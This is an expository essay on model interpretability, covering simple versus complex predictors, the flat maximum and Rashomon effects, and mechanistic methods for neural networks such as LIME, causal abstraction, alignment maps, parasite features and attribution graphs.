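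Grote treats whether accuracy and interpretability conflict as an empirical question, and new kinds of model could change the answer. Where they do conflict, he thinks the choice may depend on values. He would rather have a model that doctors understand reasonably well and that works consistently across settings than one that performs brilliantly under some conditions and fails badly under others. His preference is sensible, but being readable does not make a model stable. The asthma rule, for instance, would have failed as soon as hospitals began to send asthmatics home.

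### Fitting a line to a curve

Even a simple model that fits its data closely can give a misleading account of an effect. Suppose that y = x² exactly, with no noise and no other features, and that an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. If her values of x are evenly spread from a to b, their midpoint is m = (a + b)/2. Writing x = m + t, where t is the distance from the midpoint, gives

x² = m² + 2mt + t²

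The last term is the same at equal distances on either side of the midpoint, so it doesn't affect the line's slope. The slope is therefore 2m, or a + b, which depends entirely on which cases the analyst sampled.

| Range of x in the sample | Best line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | ŷ = 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | ŷ = x − 1/6 | 0.94 |
| 0 to 2 | ŷ = 2x − 2/3 | 0.94 |

Three analysts could study the same law and report that x has no effect, an effect of 1 or an effect of 2. They would get the same slopes if they assigned the values of x at random, so confounding does not explain the disagreement. The lines with slopes of 1 and 2 each account for 94% of the variation, so a good fit does not rule out the disagreement either. At x = 2, the second analyst's line predicts about 1.8, but the true value is 4.

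Statisticians call a model misspecified if no choice of parameters would make it match the process behind the data. Each slope of the line is still correct as an average. The true slope at any point is 2x, which averages 0 over the first range, 1 over the second and 2 over the third. An explanation therefore has to state which cases it covers. "On average, y rises by 1 per unit of x for values between 0 and 1" is true. Without the range, the same sentence would lead someone at x = 0 to expect too large a change and someone at x = 1 to expect too small a one.

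A model can fit a curve without being a black box. The formula y = x² is short and familiar, and a reader who knows it can work out the effect of x on y at any point. An additive model would show the curve in a plot. The example counts against straight-line models and supports Rudin's decision to include curves among simple models.

Dubova and colleagues describe the general problem using a distinction much like Räz's, between intrinsic interpretability (understanding the model) and external interpretability (learning about the world from it). Having few parts often makes a model easier to understand, but if it leaves out something important, people can understand it completely and still learn something false about the world. The paper cites a demonstration with LEGO prices, in which sets for older children can appear more expensive, less expensive or no different, depending on whether the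 regression includes features such as the number and weight of the pieces. All these regressions are simple enough to read, but if an analyst published only one, readers would not know that the others gave different results.

Rocca and Yarkoni make the same argument against psychologists who reject complex models as uninterpretable. Like Lipton, they point out that a linear model's weights depend on which features it includes. They cite studies in which independent teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data but got different weights and sometimes reached different conclusions. Researchers can also learn from complex models by testing how the models respond to chosen inputs. Rocca and Yarkoni conclude that psychologists should stop equating explanation with reading causes directly from a model's estimates.

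Räz's reply to Lipton applies here too, because the argument concerns external interpretability. Rocca and Yarkoni also accept that simpler models are generally preferable when the models predict about equally well.

### Few parameters and easy reading

Preferring simple models assumes that we can recognise them. Dubova and colleagues distinguish two meanings of parsimony, the scientific preference for simplicity. A model can be parsimonious because it has few meaningful components, such as causes or variables, or because it is inflexible and could fit only a narrow range of possible data. A linear predictor with 10,000 features has many components, but it can represent only linear relationships between those features and its output.

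Counting parameters is not a reliable guide to either kind. Dubova and colleagues mention a function with a single parameter that can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. A cruder function shows how this is possible. Let the parameter be

θ = 0.131128140

and let the predicted blood pressure of each patient be the next three digits after the decimal point. The first patient gets 131, the second 128 and the third 140. With enough digits, this one number could reproduce any list of measurements. It is a lookup table in disguise, and nobody could learn from it why one patient's pressure is higher than another's.

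Some models with many parameters are quite easy to understand. If only a few parameters respond to any given input, a reader may be able to follow the processing more easily than in a smaller model where all of them respond. Dubova and colleagues describe a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons. A scientist would struggle to follow the individual neurons but can understand the model by thinking about the brain areas they belong to. This depends on the scientist's expertise, which a parameter count does not measure.

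Small models do not always predict new cases better, either. Dubova and colleagues reproduce a demonstration in which the data come from a cubic curve, which has four parameters. A straight line is too simple to fit the curve, and a polynomial of degree 20 fits the noise. A cubic predicts well, but so does a polynomial of degree 1,000. When a model has far more parameters than it needs, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and common fitting methods tend to choose a smooth one. The cubic is still the clearer explanation, but accuracy alone would not distinguish it from the much larger model.

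### The flat maximum

Good predictions are also weak evidence that the weights are right. *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (Bishop and Trout, 2002) reviews many comparisons between experts and simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reported on 20 studies in which both had the same information. In nearly every clear comparison since then, the formulas have been at least as reliable as the experts, including in predicting academic performance, reoffending and the success of electroshock therapy.

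The formulas often do almost as well with the wrong weights. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that formulas could predict well even if every normalised feature had the same weight, as long as the signs were right. Bishop and Trout attribute this to the flat maximum principle. Under this principle, accuracy hardly changes as the weights move away from their best values, provided that even the best formula is not very reliable and the best features are reasonably predictive but partly redundant.

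Imagine a university that predicts degree results from school grades and an entrance test, both normalised. Each has a correlation of 0.4 with degree results, and r is their correlation with each other. If their weights are w1 and w2, the correlation between the predictions and the results is

0.4(w1 + w2) / √(w1² + w2² + 2r × w1w2)

| Weights on grades and test | Correlation with results if r = 0.8 | Correlation with results if r = 0 |
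|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

When grades and test scores overlap strongly, the university can triple the weight on either one and lose less than 0.01. A few hundred student records would not reliably show which weights were best. When the two features are unrelated, the university loses about 0.06 from the same change. The sign of each weight matters in both cases.

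So if the university chooses weights of 3 and 1 and predicts well, that doesn't confirm that grades matter three times as much as the test. The predictions would have been almost as good with the weights reversed. The principle may not apply to careless weights where a formula can predict very accurately. Bishop and Trout describe a formula that uses a vintage's age and the weather to account for 83% of the variation in auction prices of mature red Bordeaux. But in medicine, education and criminal justice, where people most want explanations, predictions are often only modestly accurate and the features often overlap.

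Bishop and Trout argue that a sense of having understood does not guarantee knowledge about the world, though many philosophers and psychologists connect that sense with a good explanation. A short formula with plausible weights can easily produce it. For example, a dean at the university could read any of the first three rows and feel that she understood why students succeed.

### Many good models, many explanations

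The flat maximum is a special case of the Rashomon effect. With r = 0.8, every weighting between 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 belongs to the university's Rashomon set if the university accepts a loss of 0.01 in the correlation. This abundance is Rudin's best argument for the existence of simple models, and it helps someone looking for a readable one, because the set includes the formula that adds the two scores. But it is also a reason not to treat any one formula as the true explanation of why students do well, because others in the set predict about equally well and weigh the causes differently.

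The consequences depend on what is being explained. If the university uses the weights 3 and 1, an applicant can get an exact account of her score, even though other formulas exist. But suppose the university admits everyone with a positive score. An applicant whose grades are one standard deviation above average and whose test result is one below scores 3 − 1 = 2 and gets in. With the weights reversed, she scores 1 − 3 = −2 and does not. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two formulas disagree about roughly one applicant in ten. Under the second formula, it would be true to tell her that her test result was too low, but the refusal would also depend on an almost arbitrary choice between two equally accurate models.

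Rudin accepts that a single model, even a simple one, is a poor basis for causal conclusions. She values interpretable models for other reasons, such as finding errors and supporting decisions, and points out that a model of reoffending can be useful even though past crimes do not cause future ones. To study causes, she recommends methods that do not depend on one model. Her group's Rashomon Importance Distribution measures how each feature's importance varies among many good models fitted to many resampled versions of the data. Another approach matches each person with others who are almost identical except for the feature in question, and compares their outcomes. Readers can inspect the matched groups, but the data must still include the confounders.

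Computers now make the first approach practical for some kinds of model. Researchers can list all the good sparse decision trees for a dataset, a task that Rudin considers practically impossible on the computers of 1984. The university could do something similar for its two features and report that grades account for between a quarter and three quarters of the total weight. This is less tidy than "grades count three times as much as the test", but it gives the dean a much better idea of what she can learn about students from her data.

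## Human-readable causal accounts of neural networks

Rudin's case for simple models does not cover image recognition and language, where she accepts that neural networks dominate. A network used for these tasks can meet the causal definition of interpretability only if people learn to read its cause-effect relations at some level above the individual parameters.

The Stanford AI Lab points out in a blog post that a neural network is a closed, deterministic system whose engineers know the causal relations between all its components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare these engineers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. But the known relations are arithmetic, and a bank that wants to know whether a network treats all groups fairly cannot learn this from a list of a billion multiplications.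 The bank needs a shorter account that still matches what the network does.

### Linear surrogates

Approximating the network with a linear predictor can give a shorter account. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, does this for one case at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The formula's weights serve as an explanation of the network's prediction.

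The weights depend on how much the copies may differ from the original. An example is the small network with two hidden units, applied to the 50-year-old who eats 8 grams of salt a day. For simplicity, the copies differ from her only in salt intake, and all copies within the chosen range count equally.

| Range of salt intake in the copies | Weight on salt in the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| 7 to 9 grams | 5.5 mmHg per gram |
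| 4 to 12 grams | 4.2 mmHg per gram |
| 0 to 16 grams | 3.7 mmHg per gram |

The first weight is exactly right for a ninth gram of salt, but none of the weights is right for a large change. If she gave up salt, the network's prediction would fall by 11 mmHg, whereas the formulas imply falls of 44, 34 and 30. LIME users therefore have to know which changes they care about before choosing a range, and even then a straight line may not fit.

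LIME also gives no information about the steps between input and output. The Stanford AI Lab describes it as a causal model with only two variables, the input and the output. Two networks that make the same predictions by different calculations would get the same explanation.

### A network that adds three numbers

Causal abstraction is a way of testing claims about the steps in between. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns their sum. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first adds x and y and then adds z. She writes this down as a small causal model:

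S = x + y

output = S + z

She also guesses where in the network S is stored, for example in a particular group of hidden units. The test has four steps.

1. Run the causal model on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. In the second run, S is 9.
2. Run the causal model on (1, 2, 3) again, but set S to 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the state of the chosen units.
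4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), replace the state of those units with the recorded one, and let the calculation continue. If the researcher is right, the network returns 12.

Geiger and colleagues call the replacement an interchange intervention. It is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and the researcher inserts a value that the network itself produces for some input.

A single success proves little. With these numbers, the network would also return 12 if the units stored y + z or x + z, because each number in the second input is three more than its counterpart in the first. The Stanford AI Lab's version of the example starts from (1, 3, 5) and avoids this coincidence.

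| What the units store | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap | Output for (1, 3, 5) after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs for which network and causal model agree after the swap / all pairs tested

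If the accuracy is 100% on every possible pair, and the same holds for the units that store z, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. This condition resembles inference equivariance, which requires a user to reach the same answer as the model by her own method. Causal abstraction also requires agreement after someone changes an intermediate state, so it can distinguish two programs that return the same outputs by different steps. Inference equivariance cannot.

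### Alignment maps and the return of linearity

A network may not store S in units of its own. Imagine a layer of two units that hold

h1 = x + y + z

h2 = x + y − z

and suppose the network's output is h1. For (1, 2, 3) the units hold 6 and 0, and for (4, 5, 6) they hold 15 and 3. Swapping the first unit gives an output of 15, and swapping the second leaves it at 6. Neither swap gives 12, although the layer clearly contains x + y.

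The researcher can find it by changing coordinates:

p = (h1 + h2) / 2

q = (h1 − h2) / 2

Here p equals x + y and q equals z. For the input (1, 2, 3), p and q are both 3. For (4, 5, 6), p is 9 and q is 6. She replaces the first input's p with 9, keeps its q at 3, and converts these values back to h1 = p + q = 12. The network now returns 12, which matches the causal model.

A reversible translation of this kind is called an alignment map. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the general procedure, which is to translate the hidden state, make the swap in the new coordinates, and translate back. In practice, a method called distributed alignment search finds the map by adjusting the map's parameters until swaps in the network produce the outputs the causal model predicts.

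The coordinate p is a weighted sum of hidden units, so the researcher has found a linear predictor of x + y inside the network. Most studies allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks represent information along directions in the space of hidden states. The network as a whole can still be non-linear, because researchers assume only that they can recover each meaningful quantity from one layer as a weighted sum of its units.

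### Results in language models

Geiger and colleagues first tried the method without alignment maps, on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT, an early language model from Google, got 88% of new cases right, and an older kind of recurrent network got 46%. They hypothesized that BERT does well because it works out how matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, relate before it compares the whole sentences.

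For each kind of phrase and each candidate location, they tried all million possible swaps among 1,000 sentence pairs, then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap succeeded. For almost every kind of phrase, the hypothesis held for BERT on a substantial share of the examples. The recurrent network's groups were much smaller.

They also trained probes, which are small models that predict a quantity from a hidden state. The probes detected information about the phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps showed that this information affected the answer at only a few of them, so a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses.

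Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the addition example on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers was more accurate than the same hypothesis about either other pair, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and cannot use the third number while it processes the second. But even that hypothesis was only partly accurate, since GPT-2 does not add in distinct stages as a person does on paper.

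Partial scores are hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the causal model might be mostly right or, as Pîslar and colleagues warn, completely misleading. They propose assigning different inputs to different causal models and leaving some inputs unexplained. On a second task, with 64 logical formulas, a single causal model explained at most about half of the inputs without any failed swaps, while some pairs explained 75% or 88%.

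A hypothesis may also get a perfect score without being informative. For example, the hypothesis that a layer stores whatever determines the final total passed at every layer of GPT-2, but it doesn't explain how the model adds. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit (a part of a network that performs some task) is trivially an interpretation of itself. A useful account has to be simpler than the network and still make claims that could turn out to be false.

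### The non-linear representation dilemma

If some quantities are not stored along straight directions, it seems natural to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The kind of abstraction they have in mind covers swaps of states that real inputs produce, as in the addition example. The proof makes five assumptions:

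- The possible inputs can be listed, as they can for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since a hidden state identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can use the state as a label for that input. After a swap, the new coordinates determine what the algorithm would return, and the map can translate them back into some hidden state that leads to that output. Such a map is in effect a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

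The experiments show that a computer can learn such maps in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs both contain equal items or both contain unequal items. With linear maps, the algorithm's intermediate steps became hard to find in the third layer of a small trained network. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer showed where the network stores these steps. A non-linear map even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random parameters.

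The other task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The researchers studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned a simple algorithm for it with models of every size, and did so with perfect accuracy when the models' parameters were still random. The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, because it assumes that the network solves it. Since those models could not carry out the algorithm, it must have come from the map.

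The maps did not work for one algorithm, which copies the first item before comparing anything. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which the researchers attribute to the maps' limited capacity. A map for the sentence task also had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a partial defence against maps that have memorised their answers, since those maps should fail.

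The other defence is to restrict the maps to linear ones. For the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would expect if they measured something real. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps may miss quantities that a network stores in another way, but without the restriction a researcher can find almost anything. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

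### Parasite features

A follow-up shows that linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an ordinary language model with one extra unit, g, which records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing later in the model uses g. Another unit, n, sets the form of the next verb, with positive values giving "are" and negative values "is".

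An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose g is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and n is −1 for both because both are singular. The map from the addition example then gives p = (g + n)/2 and q = (g − n)/2.

| Hidden state | g | n | p | q | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| The man, with p from the woman | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

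The swap changes the verb from "is" to "are", even though the model does not make verbs plural for women. The map has connected a unit that distinguishes the inputs to a unit that controls the output, and the swap carries information along a path that the model never uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, where "feature" means an internal quantity of a network, not an input variable. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has one direction that separates the inputs cleanly enough and another that controls the output. They also found such a map for the rule that verbs are plural for women in a real Pythia model, without adding a unit.

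Nobody would seriously propose that rule, but researchers had considered the second case plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units column to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, stores the carried one, then replacing that stored value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Maps that only rotate the coordinates had failed to find such a quantity, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that passed the test in many layers.

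The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on the supposed carry to add, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Earlier critics had described similar illusions, in which a swap uses directions that normally don't affect the output. Defenders of causal abstraction replied that using such directions does not by itself make an account wrong. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept this but reject parasites for a narrower reason, because the direction that separates the inputs and the one that changes the output have nothing to do with each other in the model's normal operation. They also offer a check. In real subject-verb agreement, the states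 of singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, whereas in a parasite the two directions are at right angles.

### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction needs a hypothesis to test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method, developed by researchers at Anthropic, that can suggest one. The researchers first train a substitute for part of the network, built from internal features that often respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. Most of these features are inactive at any one time. The researchers then produce an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

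They then hold some parts of the computation, most importantly the attention patterns, fixed at their values for that prompt. Attention patterns determine how much the network draws on each earlier word. Suppose one step computes 0.7 × A + 0.3 × B, where A and B come from two earlier words. Normally the shares 0.7 and 0.3 also depend on the text, so changing A's word could change them. With the shares fixed, A has a constant weight of 0.7. The direct effects between internal features are then linear, and a reader can add up contributions as in the blood-pressure formula.

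In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a clear graph doesn't explain why the network attended to particular words, because the method holds attention fixed. Each graph describes a single prompt, as LIME describes a single case, but it includes intermediate steps that researchers can test by intervention.

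### Explaining by mechanism

This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose boundaries researchers have often drawn loosely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must have four properties:

- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not a larger product that adds search tools or several models.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions.
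- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so an experiment could show it to be wrong.

An explanation must describe cause and effect, rather than a correlation or the purpose of some part of the network. It must also match the network's intermediate states, layer by layer, so a formula from LIME does not qualify even if it predicts every output correctly.

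This is stricter than the causal definition of interpretability and, unlike that definition, classifies explanations. It does not imply that every network has an explanation that people can follow. For that, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise to new cases. They argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. The addition and carrying experiments give it mixed support, since GPT-2's middle layers matched no single simple algorithm and Llama 3.1 apparently adds without the step that people learn at school.

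### Which evidence supports which claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three levels to such research, using the example of a language model that refuses dangerous requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a hidden state, this association shows that the state contains information about refusal, but not that the model uses it. If researchers change the hidden state and the model refuses more often, they have shown the effect of an intervention on the prompts they tested. This does not establish that they have found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work on new attempts to trick the model.

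They argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports, and give examples from common methods. One such method, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from a large learned set.

| Method | Claim researchers would like to make | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The internal features are the network's own unique set of concepts | They reproduce the hidden states well (association) |
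| Automatic descriptions of internal features | An internal feature stands for the concept in its description | The description predicts when it is active in new text (association) |
| Circuit discovery | A circuit is a key cause of some behaviour | Removing it changes the outputs on the tested prompts (intervention) |

Counterfactual claims concern a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a prompt that tricked it. Joshi and colleagues consider these claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too strong when researchers can specify the change in numbers, because they can rerun the prompt with the altered state. But the claims are hard to verify when researchers describe the change in human terms. For example, whether the model would have refused if it had considered the request dangerous has a definite answer only if researchers know which change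 of state corresponds to considering a request dangerous.

### Completeness, uniqueness and labels

A causal account of a network can be true and still leave out much of what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond that people always interpret a network at some chosen level of precision, never completely. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. This reply is fair as long as researchers report how much their accounts leave out, as Pîslar and colleagues do by counting the inputs that their causal models don't explain.

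A deeper problem is that a causal account of a network may not be unique. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps, and other researchers have found that several causal models can fit the same network. This resembles the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same dataset. Joshi and colleagues answer that researchers should state which accounts they cannot distinguish with their evidence. If those accounts all predict the same result from a particular change to the model, someone who wants to make that change does not need to know which account is correct.

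The labels given to a network's internal features are also open to doubt, since people assign them only after training, by looking at when the features are active. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic descriptions can score well even on networks with random structure. They also point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no method can show which of the two a feature represents. They favour collecting data in which the concepts vary separately, because researchers can then prove, under suitable assumptions, that a method recovers them.

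Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that anyone could remove human assumptions entirely. Even a sparse autoencoder, which is trained without labels, relies on the assumptions that networks represent concepts linearly and that only a few concepts are active at once. The choice of assumptions also depends on what people can understand, because the explanations are for them. But if replacing one internal state with another reliably changes a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, the effect is real whether or not "Texas" is the best description of the state that was replaced.
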